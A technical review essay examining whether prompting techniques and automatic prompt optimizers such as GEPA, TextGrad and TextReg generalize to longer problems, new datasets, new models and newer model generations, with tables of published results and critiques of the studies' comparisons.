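| 3 | 3 | 99.3% | 75.9% | +23.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 79.3% | 5.1% | +74.1 |
| 3 and 5 | 3 | 100.0% | 51.0% | +49.0 |
| 3 and 5 | 9 | 90.4% | 5.7% | +84.7 |

When a model trained on three-step problems wrote out its steps, its accuracy fell by 20 points as the problems grew from three steps to nine. This drop shows that chain-of-thought generalizes imperfectly to longer problems, but the drop alone leaves out the comparison with direct answers. The accuracy of direct answers collapsed over the same range, so the gain from chain-of-thought more than tripled.

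The method's gain over the baseline shrank from 81 points to 22 after training on single steps, but the ratio of their accuracies rose from about 8 to about 33. When the baseline is close to zero, the gain in points can't be much larger than the method's own score, so it has to shrink as that score falls. A developer would probably ignore both comparisons and reject the method because it was wrong 78% of the time. Evaluators should therefore publish both the method's score and the baseline's, so readers can make whichever comparison they need.

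These results also show that long chains fail because individual steps become less reliable in longer problems. If every step had the same independent chance of going wrong, nine-step accuracy would be the cube of three-step accuracy. That would be 77% for the model trained on single steps, which actually scored 22%, and 98% for the model trained on three steps, which scored 79%. A likely reason is that the steps in longer problems differ from those in the training data. For example, the model trained on single operations had no training examples with eight more operations left to do.

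Liang and colleagues' theory allows for this. They prove that when each step resembles the steps in training, the error on the whole problem is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the individual steps, and that the constant doesn't grow with the number of steps. Otherwise, the bound has an extra term for every step, which measures how much the model's error can differ between the training steps and the new ones.

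### From small trained models to large prompted ones

One objection to the "Mirage" study is that its models are too small. Sean Goedecke, who criticised the paper on his blog, describes it as training a transformer with about 600,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The revised paper partly addresses this objection. Zhao and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and found the same pattern. They also fine-tuned two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter task. Both scored 100% on familiar questions, but on new combinations LLaMA scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%. After training on two-step questions, both scored 0% on one-step questions, and on three-step questions LLaMA scored 0% and Qwen 0.26%.

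Size therefore doesn't explain the failures, but large models in general don't necessarily fail this way. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model from the same Qwen3 family on problems of a single length, and it did well on longer ones. After training on three-step problems, it scored 95.7% on five-step problems. It also did fairly well on new combinations of operations. In a separate experiment, they included one operation in training only by itself, never in multi-step problems. Accuracy on nine-step problems that could include this operation was between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation.

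The two studies differ in several ways that could account for this. Liang and colleagues used five operations, which makes it much harder for a model to guess the next one from the last. They also trained on far less data. Their three-step training set had about 1,660 problems, while Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned for 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples counting repeats. That much training on one narrow format may teach a model to produce the format whatever the question is. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, but it is plausible that the "Mirage" results are more about narrow training than about reasoning in steps.

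All three studies also test prompting only indirectly, because the experimenters taught models to write steps by adjusting the weights. A developer who adds "Let's think step by step" relies instead on what the model has already learned from a huge variety of text. The developer can also explain the task. Zhao and colleagues' models had to infer what F1 meant from examples, but a user can tell a chatbot that it means shifting each letter by 13 places. The experiments are good evidence that written steps can, but don't always, extend a model's abilities to unfamiliar inputs. They don't show how often asking for steps will help a particular large model.

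None of the three tested a frontier reasoning model either. The natural baseline for such a model would be the same model with its reasoning switched off, tested on both the familiar and the unfamiliar questions. Without this comparison, a high score would not show that the reasoning helped.

### Planning problems and school maths

Researchers had earlier tested prompted models that had no special training, though those models are now outdated. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) examined chain-of-thought prompting in planning. Zhao and colleagues cite it as showing that language models fail to generalize on planning tasks.

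*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) found that when major models were given worked examples of planning, their responses matched the style of the examples but often reached incorrect plans. The paper argues that a chain of thought encourages one line of reasoning from start to finish, while planning often requires trying a route, finding that it fails and going back. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the models also had trouble tracking where the blocks were as they carried out a plan.

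The second problem also affected another prompting method in the same experiments, so it isn't evidence against chain-of-thought in particular. The way a prompt lays out the steps may also make a difference. Liang and colleagues retrained their model to write steps that no longer restated the remaining operations and the current input. Average accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 95.6% at three steps, but from 85.4% to 67.6% at seven. A developer might therefore get better results on long problems by asking the model to restate this information at every step, though Liang and colleagues tested this by training, not prompting. A test of chain-of-thought on longer problems is also partly a test of one layout, and a test on short problems may not reveal which layout is better.

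*GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), is the best-known study of altered questions in school maths. Zhao and colleagues cite it among the evidence that irrelevant changes to a problem, such as a distracting phrase, can substantially lower a model's performance, and add that models often work the irrelevant detail into their reasoning. This weakness could increase or reduce the gain from chain-of-thought, because a model that writes out its steps can include the distraction in its calculation but also has a chance to set it aside, which a direct answer doesn't allow. The drop in accuracy doesn't show which effect is stronger, and neither would a higher score from a newer model.

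### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning offers a different comparison, because a developer who has some labelled examples can either put them in the prompt or train on them. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* compares the two on film reviews, using three versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Each version received five labelled reviews, either as examples in the prompt or as training data:

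| Model | Few-shot prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 48.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-2 | 49.5% | 85.5% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 53.5% | 87.0% |

The reviews are either positive or negative, so guessing would score about 50%. With roughly 200 test reviews, none of the prompting scores is clearly better than that. The prompted models had hardly learned the task, so this is a poor test of whether prompting generalizes. The fine-tuning scores are surprisingly high for training on five reviews, and it would be worth repeating the experiment before relying on them.

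The paper also reports that fine-tuning is more robust. When the prompt's labels changed to "good" and "bad", prompting accuracy dropped sharply, especially for GPT-2 Medium, while the fine-tuned models stayed accurate. However, changing the label words changes the prompted models' task but hardly changes the task of the fine-tuned models, which choose between two fixed classes instead of writing a label. The paper also doesn't test either approach on reviews from another source.

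### Does robustness to altered text predict robustness to new data?

Tests with altered text are much easier to create than labelled data from a new source, so it would be useful if methods that did well on the first also did well on the second. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, looked for this correlation in three open models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B.

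They tested two prompting methods. AHP has the model look for suspicious text in the input, rewrite it, answer and then check the answer. In-context rewriting (ICR) shows the model some typical inputs and has it rewrite the new input in the same style before answering. Two of the four benchmarks contained deliberately altered text: part of PromptRobust, the collection of damaging prompts described earlier, and AdvGLUE++, which covers several language tasks. The other two were Flipkart, a set of product reviews from an online shop, and DDXPlus, a set of medical diagnosis problems.

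Yang and colleagues also ran every model without either method, so their results give the gain on each benchmark. These are the gains in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model and method | PromptRobust | AdvGLUE++ | Flipkart | DDXPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, AHP | −9.2 | +1.2 | +6.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, ICR | −0.4 | +7.6 | −4.0 | unclear |
| Llama 2 13B, AHP | −19.1 | −7.2 | +4.8 | −1.5 |
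| Llama 2 13B, ICR | +3.5 | −1.2 | −0.5 | −5.0 |
| Mixtral, AHP | +5.3 | −1.2 | +4.0 | +6.6 |
| Mixtral, ICR | −11.0 | +5.8 | +4.3 | +4.0 |

The unclear entry is probably a typo in the paper. It lists 60% accuracy and 16% recall, but accuracy and recall are identical in every other DDXPlus result. The true accuracy is therefore likely 16%, which would make the gain 2 points instead of 46.

To measure the link, Yang and colleagues rescaled the accuracies on each benchmark, plotted accuracy on altered text against accuracy on new data, and fitted a straight line for each model. The slope was about zero for Llama 2 7B, negative for Llama 2 13B and positive for Mixtral. They suggest that model size and architecture may influence the relationship, but they admit that one bad result on one benchmark strongly affected their conclusion. Each line is fitted to only a few points, and the probable typing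 error may have affected one of them.

The data from other fields are also limited. DDXPlus contributed only 100 problems, so a difference of 4 or 5 points could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues took 300 reviews from Flipkart, all between 150 and 160 characters long. They assumed both datasets were unfamiliar to the models, but later suspected that the Flipkart reviews might be more familiar to Mixtral than to the Llama models.

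Yang and colleagues wrote a second version of the AHP prompts that tells the model to look for unusual text instead of malicious text. On DDXPlus, it raised Mixtral's accuracy from 37% to 60% but lowered Llama 2 7B's from 14% to 5%. These differences are too large to put down to chance, and testing only one of the models would have given the wrong impression of the other.

The gains in the table are easier to interpret than the fitted lines. AHP lowered Llama 2 13B's score by 19 points on PromptRobust and raised it by 5 points on Flipkart, so a developer who had screened methods with altered prompts would have rejected one that helped on product reviews. In five of the six rows, a method helped on one of the two benchmarks of altered text and hurt on the other, though some of these differences are tiny. If gains on one set of altered text predict gains on another this poorly, they are unlikely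 to be good predictors of gains on data from a new source.

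## Experiments that optimize a prompt and then move it

People designed AHP and in-context rewriting by hand. A prompt optimizer instead repeatedly rewrites a prompt to raise its score on particular examples, so there is more reason to suspect that its gains depend on those examples. To test this, researchers optimize a prompt on one set of questions and then run it unchanged on other questions, models or tasks.

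### How an optimizer works

Most recent optimizers work much like ProTeGi and repeat five steps:

1. The target model, which will eventually use the prompt, answers a small batch of training questions.
2. A program compares its answers with the correct ones and collects the errors.
3. A second model, usually a stronger one, reads the errors and explains in words what is wrong with the prompt.
4. The second model rewrites the prompt to fix the problem.
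5. The program scores the new prompt on a separate set of validation questions and decides whether to keep it.

TextGrad is a well-known optimizer of this kind. Its criticism is called a "textual gradient", after the numerical gradients used to train models, although TextGrad calculates no derivatives. In the experiments in *TextReg*, a paper introducing an optimizer of the same name, TextGrad ran for 12 rounds of three training questions each. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the questions, and GPT-4o wrote the criticism and the new prompts.

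GEPA keeps a pool of prompts instead of a single one. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a prompt can stay in the pool if it does best on some validation questions, even if its average is lower. The second model reads the full record of each attempt, including the reasoning, before it proposes a rewrite. GEPA then tries the rewrite on a small batch and runs the full validation set only if the batch score improves.

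Giummarra and colleagues published the history of one such search, on competition maths problems from MATH-500 with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the target model. The starting prompt contained only an instruction to solve the problem and put the answer in a box. The first rewrite included instructions to write only the boxed answer and to prefer exact values to decimals, and it raised the validation score from 0.859 to 0.868. The second added instructions for writing multiple-choice answers and reminders about some areas of maths, and it raised the score to 0.919. GEPA discarded two other rewrites after the small batch and kept another in the pool, which scored 0.912. On 250 held-out problems, the winning prompt raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8%.

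### Where narrow rules enter

*TextReg* contrasts two instructions for an object-counting task. Telling the model to list each item before giving the total is useful for any list, while telling it to count tomatoes as vegetables is useful only if a question mentions tomatoes. If one of the three errors in a batch involved a tomato, the model that revises the prompt could easily propose the tomato rule.

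The selection step often won't remove such a rule. If no validation question mentions tomatoes, the rule will barely affect the validation score, and the optimizer may keep it. After a dozen rounds the prompt can contain many rules like this, and the target model has to process all of them even when none applies to the question.

*TextReg* describes the problem by multiplying a prompt's length in tokens by 1 minus the average scope of its instructions, where scope runs from 0 (never relevant) to 1 (always relevant). For example, a hypothetical 300-token prompt with an average scope of 0.2 gets 240, and a 100-token prompt with an average scope of 0.8 gets 20. This value can't be measured directly, because an instruction's scope depends on all the inputs it might meet. The TextReg optimizer instead measures the length and uses a model to judge whether the latest edit made the rules narrower.

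An overfitted prompt can still be an improvement. If optimization reduces the error by 10 points on the training data but only 4 points on new data, the new prompt is overfitted under the definition in *TextReg*, but it is better than the original on both. A developer should go back to the original prompt only if the optimized one does worse on new data.

### From validation questions to held-out questions

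The smallest move is to new questions from the same source. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) ran their own optimizer on five benchmarks with two small OpenAI models. The 17 prompts it edited gained an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 points on held-out ones, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. The validation questions also supplied errors for the second model to read, which probably made the validation gains larger.

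Twelve of the 17 prompts did better on validation questions, but three of those 12 did worse on the held-out test. Each of the three got only one fewer question right, on test sets of 30 to 66 questions, so this is weak evidence that those prompts hurt accuracy.

Individual answers changed much more. On 49 questions about whether a statement counts as hearsay under American law, the optimized prompt for GPT-4o-mini corrected eight wrong answers and made nine correct ones wrong. Accuracy fell by only 2 points, even though the result changed on a third of the questions. Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt and confirmed that some answers would have changed anyway. On other benchmarks, the changes were mostly in one direction. For GPT-4.1 Mini on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, optimization corrected 12 answers and made two correct ones wrong.

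Giummarra and colleagues compared GEPA with SkillOpt, which edits a separate document of advice that the target model reads before each task. SkillOpt accepts an edit only if it improves the score on a set of selection questions, which serve as validation questions. They tested both methods on MATH-500 and on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two of ten supplied paragraphs. The table gives changes in points. GEPA's validation score also includes points for format and completed calls, so GEPA's two columns aren't on quite the same scale.

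| Target model and benchmark | Optimizer | Change on validation or selection questions | Change on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, HotpotQA | GEPA | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, HotpotQA | SkillOpt | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, MATH-500 | GEPA | +6.0 | +5.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, MATH-500 | SkillOpt | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, HotpotQA | GEPA | kept the original prompt | 0.0 |
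| Qwen3.8-27B, HotpotQA | SkillOpt | +15.6 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MATH-500 | GEPA | +5.1 | +7.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MATH-500 | SkillOpt | +6.0 | +3.6 |

Some of the gain on validation questions may be luck, since the optimizer keeps the best of several scores. For *k* prompts scored on the same *n* questions, Giummarra and colleagues estimate that luck alone adds roughly

(*σ* / √*n*) × √(2 ln *k*)

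where *σ* is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between the new prompt's score and the old one's. Unlike Li and Long's worst-case limit, this estimate uses the variation that the researchers observed. For SkillOpt on MATH-500 with DeepSeek, there were 20 candidate edits and 50 selection questions, and *σ* was 0.24. The formula gives 8.3 points, so the observed 6 points could easily have been luck, and nearly all of them vanished on held-out problems. For GEPA on the same benchmark, with three candidates and 100 questions, it gives 3.4 points. GEPA's gain was larger than that, and it held up.

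Selection luck is a less convincing explanation for SkillOpt's reversal with Qwen on HotpotQA. Giummarra and colleagues didn't apply the formula to that run, but 15.6 points is about twice the 7.9 that it gives for the equivalent DeepSeek run. The starting scores also differ by far more than chance would explain. Before any edit, the model scored 62.0 on the 100 selection questions, while the minimal prompt scored 82.2 on the 500 held-out questions, even though both sets came from the same shuffled data. The two scores were probably measured under different conditions, and the accepted edit may have fixed a problem that the final test didn't have.

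The harmful edit in the DeepSeek run is easier to explain because it added an instruction to include qualifying words and phrases in answers, and the scorer takes off marks for extra words. Unlike the narrow tomato rule, this instruction could lower the score on many questions.

### A research agent with an answer key in its prompt

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to optimize two system prompts in a system that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. One prompt is for a model that plans the work, and the other is for a model that does the searching. The reward, which runs from 0 to 1, is zero if the report gives the wrong answer. Otherwise it depends on the citations, for example on whether the cited page supports the claim.

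GEPA had 24 tasks for training and 24 for validation. The test had 500 tasks on 254 topics, none of which appeared in the training or validation data. The researchers repeated the whole optimization three times:

| Run | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 tasks with unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

The gain on unseen topics was statistically significant in every run but always smaller than the validation gain. The third run had the smallest validation gain but still beat the first run on the test. In the first run, the new prompts improved 287 test tasks, made 147 worse and left 66 unchanged.

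Lumer and colleagues read the winning prompts from this run and found that nearly half of the text was a list of training questions with their answers. These answers couldn't have contributed much to the inflated validation gain, because the training and validation topics didn't overlap. They didn't help on the 24 training questions either, where the new prompts gained 0.090, about the same as on unseen topics.

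A likely reason is that the agent already found the right answer to 92% of those questions by searching. Most of the reward still available was for better citations, which a list of answers can't provide. Memorized answers can raise the score when it depends only on the answer. In a separate check, Mitra and Mahmud deliberately let their optimizer see the test questions, and accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they kept the questions hidden.

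Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference between the validation and test gains to lucky selection on a small, noisy set. The formula above supports this. The first run had six rewrites and 24 validation tasks, and the test results imply a *σ* of about 0.32. With these values, the formula gives a difference of 0.12, and the actual difference was 0.123. The match is partly a coincidence, because the formula overstates the effect by about half with only six candidates, but luck could still account for much of the difference.

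The rest of the prompt was general advice, such as putting the answer first, attaching each citation to a single claim and checking that the cited page supports it. Lumer and colleagues removed the list of answers and two examples that contained answers, then tested what was left on 100 unseen tasks. The full prompt had gained 0.083. The shortened one gained 0.047, although the uncertainty interval included zero. They made this version by deleting text from the optimizer's prompt, but they call it hand-written and conclude that a practitioner could get most of the improvement without a search. The experiment doesn't show that someone who had never seen the optimizer's prompt would have thought of the same rules.

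### From one dataset to another

An early study of larger changes in the data is *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Using an optimizer called APE and a version of GPT-3.5, it tuned prompts on one dataset and tested them on another dataset for the same general task. In all, Li and colleagues tested 30 such pairs from six tasks. They compared each moved prompt with one that APE had tuned on the new dataset itself. These are some of the results:

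| Test data | Prompt tuned on the test dataset | Prompt tuned on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| DROP, questions whose answers are phrases | 63.1 | 20.1 (DROP, numerical answers) |
| Yelp reviews | 79.7 | 69.1 (Flipkart reviews) |
| HANS, sentence pairs designed to mislead | 68.4 | 67.2 (RTE, ordinary sentence pairs) |
| DROP, questions whose answers are numbers | 51.9 | 57.7 (DROP, phrases) |
| SocialIQA, questions about social situations | 75.6 | 79.9 (OpenbookQA, science questions) |

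Three of the six tasks had large drops for some pairs, and three had little or none. A plausible explanation for the collapse on DROP is that a prompt tuned on numerical answers may tell the model to reply with a number. A prompt moved in the other direction scored higher than the prompt tuned on numbers. The amount of change in the data doesn't predict the size of the drop very well. HANS is designed to trip up systems that do well on ordinary sentence pairs, but the moved prompt lost only about a point there, while a prompt moved from one shop's reviews to another site's lost more than 10 points.

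Li and colleagues looked for a measure that would predict these results. For reviews, the moved prompt usually did best when the two datasets had similar vocabulary and similar proportions of positive and negative labels. They also suggest that the OpenbookQA prompt did well on other datasets because OpenbookQA has more varied wording. But they say their measures don't explain the results on every task.

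Their comparison also leaves out the unoptimized prompt, so it doesn't show whether the moved prompts were still an improvement. The results also varied a lot across the five repetitions. The standard deviation for prompts moved from Flipkart to Yelp was 8.7 points, so some of those prompts probably transferred well and others badly.

*TextReg* does include a plain prompt that asks the model to think step by step. The experiment tuned prompts on three sources: puzzles about the order of three objects, puzzles that track three objects as people swap them, and GSM8K. The tests used the same puzzles with five and seven objects, and two other sets of school maths problems, SVAMP and MultiArith. The optimizers were TextGrad, TextReg and REVOLVE, which also tracks how the model's responses change from round to round. These are the results for Phi-3.5-Mini, one of four small models in the test,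 averaged over four optimization runs:

| Test data | Plain prompt | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, 5 objects | 57.0 | 46.1 | 43.4 | 57.9 |
| Ordering, 7 objects | 50.5 | 46.4 | 38.7 | 55.2 |
| Swapping, 5 objects | 89.6 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 94.1 |
| Swapping, 7 objects | 89.1 | 92.8 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
| SVAMP | 90.4 | 80.6 | 87.0 | 88.5 |
| MultiArith | 97.0 | 86.8 | 95.1 | 94.7 |

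Phi did worse with REVOLVE than with the plain prompt on all six sets. The paper's headline result, a gain of 11.8 points for TextReg over TextGrad, comes from the first row. In that row, TextReg beat the plain prompt by only 0.9 points, so most of the 11.8-point gap is due to TextGrad scoring below the plain prompt.

Phi is the worst case for the older optimizers, though. Across all four models and six test sets, TextGrad's prompts did worse than the plain prompt in 14 of 24 comparisons, better in seven and equally well in three. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, TextGrad raised accuracy on the seven-object swapping puzzles from 48.5% to 66.7%. TextReg's prompts did better than the plain prompt in 21 of the 24 comparisons.

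On new three-object swapping puzzles, with the model used for tuning, TextGrad's prompts scored 89.8% and TextReg's 86.0%. A developer who relied on this ordinary held-out test would have picked TextGrad, although its prompts did worse than TextReg's on the longer puzzles when averaged over the four new models.

These changes in the data are mild, since seven-object puzzles have the same rules as three-object ones and all three maths sets contain similar problems. The model changed at the same time as the data, because none of the four test models was the one used for tuning. An additional experiment partly separates the two changes. When the optimizers tuned their prompts on Llama-3-8B itself, still with three-object puzzles, accuracy on the seven-object swapping puzzles changed as follows:

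| Optimizer | Prompt tuned on Qwen2.5-7B | Prompt tuned on Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 38.0 | 47.6 |
| REVOLVE | 41.8 | 46.6 |
| TextReg | 48.3 | 50.8 |

When only the number of objects changed, all three optimizers beat the plain prompt's 36.5% on these puzzles by at least 10 points. Most of TextGrad's gain disappeared when the model changed too. TextReg led TextGrad by 10.3 points when both changed and by 3.2 when only the number of objects did. The same effect didn't appear on Phi, where TextGrad scored 91.6% on the same puzzles with a prompt tuned on Phi and 92.8% with one tuned on Qwen.

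TextReg also used more computation, making 174 calls to GPT-4o in each run compared with TextGrad's 84. With a similar number of calls, which it used to choose among eight rewrites at each step, TextGrad's average score on the five-object ordering puzzles rose from 49.8% to 54.9%, close to TextReg's 56.9%. TextReg still scored higher on all four sets of longer puzzles, but its lead shrank from 5.4 to 9.0 points to between 0.5 and 5.4 points.

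### From one model to another

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) moves prompts between models while keeping the questions the same. Lesort and colleagues optimized prompts for eight models on 559 chess puzzles and tested them on another 559. They then ran the best prompt from each of seven models on all the other models. They had no improved prompt for the eighth model.

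Of the 49 combinations, 31 improved on the receiving model's plain prompt, 16 did worse and two made no difference. The prompt from Jev 1.13, a weak model that picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, helped all seven other models. The gains ranged from 0.18 points (one puzzle) to 3.1 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most, solving 17.6% of the puzzles with Jev's prompt, compared with 16.3% with its own prompt optimized by the best method.

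When prompts were tested on the model they were optimized for, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, with the best optimizer raising its average from 26.3% to 33.9%. But Flash Lite's best prompt made five of the seven other models worse. A developer therefore can't choose a prompt for a new model based on how much it helped the old one.

Lesort and colleagues chose each source prompt by its score on the same puzzles they used for the transfer test. This inflates the gains on the model each prompt was optimized for more than the gains on other models, but even the transferred prompts had some advantage on these puzzles.

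Prompts for models that read images transferred more consistently in *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Most optimizers show the second model only the question, the wrong answer and the right one, even when the question is about a picture. Liu and colleagues built an optimizer that also shows it the picture. They tuned prompts on three other models and ran them on Qwen3.5-4B, with these average scores on eight benchmarks:

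| Prompt used on Qwen3.5-4B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| New optimizer, tuned on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.5% |
| New optimizer, tuned on LLaVA-1.6-7B | 72.1% |
| New optimizer, tuned on Phi-3.5-vision | 73.1% |
| New optimizer, tuned on Qwen3.5-4B | 75.0% |
| TextGrad, tuned on Qwen3.5-4B | 70.3% |
| DSPy, tuned on Qwen3.5-4B | 72.0% |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that every moved prompt beat TextGrad, even though TextGrad had tuned its prompt on the receiving model. But DSPy, a stronger optimization tool in this test, did about as well as the moved prompts when tuned on the receiving model. The transfer experiment has only one receiving model and no unoptimized prompt for comparison, so it shows that the moved prompts are competitive but not how much they help. The same Qwen model wrote all the new optimizer's prompts, which may have made them easier for another Qwen model to follow.

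### From puzzles to play

Lesort and colleagues also changed the task. They took three models whose puzzle scores had improved significantly and had them play up to ten moves against Stockfish, a strong chess program, from ten starting positions. They measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's preferred move, in hundredths of a pawn.

The average loss per move fell slightly for all three models, but none of the changes was statistically significant. For Flash Lite it fell from 56 to 53, even though the model's puzzle score had risen by more than a quarter. The other two models had average losses in the thousands, presumably because a move that allows a forced checkmate is scored as a huge loss. These averages depend heavily on a few very bad moves, so this test could have missed a real improvement. Some other measures were more encouraging. For example, Qwen3.8-27B was checkmated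 in 14 of 30 games with its original prompt and nine with the optimized one.

A chess puzzle usually has one winning sequence, while the opening of a game has many reasonable moves. A prompt that advises looking first for checks and captures could therefore help with puzzles but be of little use in a quiet position. Someone who wants a prompt for playing chess would do better to optimize it on games.

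### What separates the successes from the failures

No study here varies all the likely causes, but some include useful comparisons. One likely cause is whether the prompt fixes a problem that other models share. Jev can only choose legal moves, so its prompt couldn't raise the score by correcting the format of its answers. Any real gain had to come from choosing better moves, and the same advice could help other models. In contrast, the best prompts for Flash Lite were mostly worked examples, which may have suited that model in particular. This explanation is tentative because it rests on two prompts that also differ in other ways.

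The image prompts that transferred well contained procedures. For charts, the new optimizer produced an instruction to read the axis labels, units and legend before comparing values, whereas TextGrad's prompt for the same benchmark was mostly advice to be precise. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, TextGrad produced an instruction to ignore text that the model couldn't verify by looking at the picture. TextGrad scored 63.8% on that benchmark, compared with 71.5% for the new optimizer.

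The way an optimizer collects errors also affects what it writes. Liu and colleagues' system looks for patterns among as many as 30 errors at a time, so a rule about a single picture is less likely to end up in the prompt. When they replaced this step with descriptions of the individual pictures, the average on Qwen3.5-4B fell from 75.0% to 72.8%. To the same end, TextReg has a model label each criticism as a general rule, a patch for one case or a matter of style. It discards the patches and the style advice, and records which general rules recur.

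TextReg also checks whether each rewrite has made the prompt longer or its rules narrower, and triggers a more compact rewrite if so. Removing this check raised average accuracy on new three-object puzzles from 88.8% to 90.1% but lowered it on longer puzzles. Prompt length only partly explains these results. TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 246 in the first three rounds, and accuracy on seven-object puzzles rose by a point. REVOLVE's final prompts were shorter than TextReg's, at 131 tokens against 160, but had lower accuracy on the seven-object puzzles.

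Detailed feedback also seems to help. Lumer and colleagues normally told GEPA which aspects of a citation were weak, such as a broken link or a page that didn't support the claim. On 120 tasks with unseen topics, the average gain was 0.075 with this feedback and −0.021 when GEPA received only the total reward. Each average comes from just two optimization runs, and GEPA found no improvement in one of the runs without detailed feedback, so the negative average comes mainly from one prompt. Still, it makes sense that a second model would write better advice if it knew what had gone wrong.

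Some tasks have few problems that a better prompt can fix. On HotpotQA, Giummarra and colleagues also tried a prompt that a person had written with standard techniques, and it scored about 2 points below the one-line original on both models. On MATH-500, by contrast, there were correctable problems with how the model presented its answers, and GEPA found several. An optimizer proposes rewrites whether or not there is much to fix. With Qwen on HotpotQA, GEPA's validation step rejected all the rewrites and returned the original prompt, while SkillOpt accepted one of its 20 edits and made the model worse.

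## Replications on newer models

Moving a prompt between models of the same period is a fairly mild test. By the time a paper on a technique appears, many readers have a newer model than the one it tested. Several groups have therefore retested published techniques on later models.

### Thirty-five tools against a single prompt

The broadest of these tests comes from software engineering. *What Survives the Next Model?* (Salsabil, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single prompt to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could replace the tools presented in 35 papers from that year's International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), the field's flagship conference. Each tool uses a language model for a task such as repairing faulty code or finding security holes. Many do more than prompt a model. Some also analyse programs with conventional software, and a few train their own models.

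Salsabil and colleagues gave a language model each paper, with at least one example of the tool's input and output, and had it write two prompts. One prompt described the task and included the examples. The other also listed the steps of the paper's own method. Sonnet 4.6 then answered each item in one call, without tools, feedback or a second attempt. They scored the answers with the paper's own measure and compared the scores with its published result. They capped spending on calls to the model at $15 per paper.

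The single prompt clearly beat the tool for 13 of 35 papers (37%), lost for 13 and had mixed results for nine. Adding the mixed results to the wins gives 63%, so Salsabil and colleagues conclude that a single prompt can effectively replace between 37% and 63% of the tools.

The upper figure is too generous, because a prompt with mixed results often isn't good enough to replace the tool. One tool looks for vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The single prompt found all 111 vulnerabilities in the test, while the tool missed eight, but the prompt also raised at least 176 false alarms and the tool raised none. In another mixed case, the prompts never beat the tool, and at best they tied with it on four datasets and lost on two.

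The lower figure also slightly overstates how well the prompts did. Salsabil and colleagues used the better of the two prompts for each paper, and in two of the 13 wins, the prompt without the paper's method scored below the tool. One of those two wins was by 90.9 to 90.1, and the difference was not tested for statistical significance. A third win covers code repair in 11 programming languages, but both prompts scored about 20 points below the tool in Java.

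### Which tools held out

The prompt won for six of the nine papers on generating code and three of the six on repairing it. It did badly at finding bugs, with seven losses and three mixed results. Salsabil and colleagues also sorted the tools by strategy. These are the results for five of their seven categories, and some tools count in more than one:

| What the tool does | Prompt won | Mixed | Prompt lost |
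|---|---|---|---|
| Generates several answers and selects among them | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Splits the reasoning into stages or among several agents | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Uses test results, compiler messages or other feedback | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Supplies extra facts about the project | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Applies rules or procedures for a specialised field | 1 | 0 | 4 |

One of the tools that supply extra facts looks for smart contracts that would accept the same digital signature twice. It first extracts the code that affects the signature check, using conventional program analysis. Its F1 score was 88, compared with 40 for the better prompt.

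Describing the paper's method in the prompt made little overall difference. The prompt without the method did better for 14 papers, the one with it did better for 12, and results for the other nine were split. A likely reason is that describing a program analysis doesn't let the model run it. Salsabil and colleagues suspect that steps the model can't carry out distract it. Including the method made the prompts 80% longer on average and raised the cost per paper by about 15%.

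### The missing comparison

In this study, the model and the technique change at the same time. Some invented scores show why that matters:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 50% | 75% |
| Published technique | 60% | ? |

Salsabil and colleagues compare the newer model's 75% with a plain prompt to the older model's 60% with the technique. The 15-point difference is the model's improvement under a plain prompt (25 points) minus the technique's gain on the older model (10 points), so it doesn't depend on how the technique scores on the newer model, which is missing. If the technique scores 85% there, it still adds 10 points, which a developer would lose by dropping it. If it scores 75% or less, it no longer helps. The study therefore shows that newer models with plain prompts can easily beat many published results, but not that the techniques behind those results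 have stopped working.

The models differ in size as well as age. Some of the tools ran on open models with about 7 billion parameters, which a company might choose because it can run them on its own machines. A good result for Sonnet 4.6 is of limited use to such a company.

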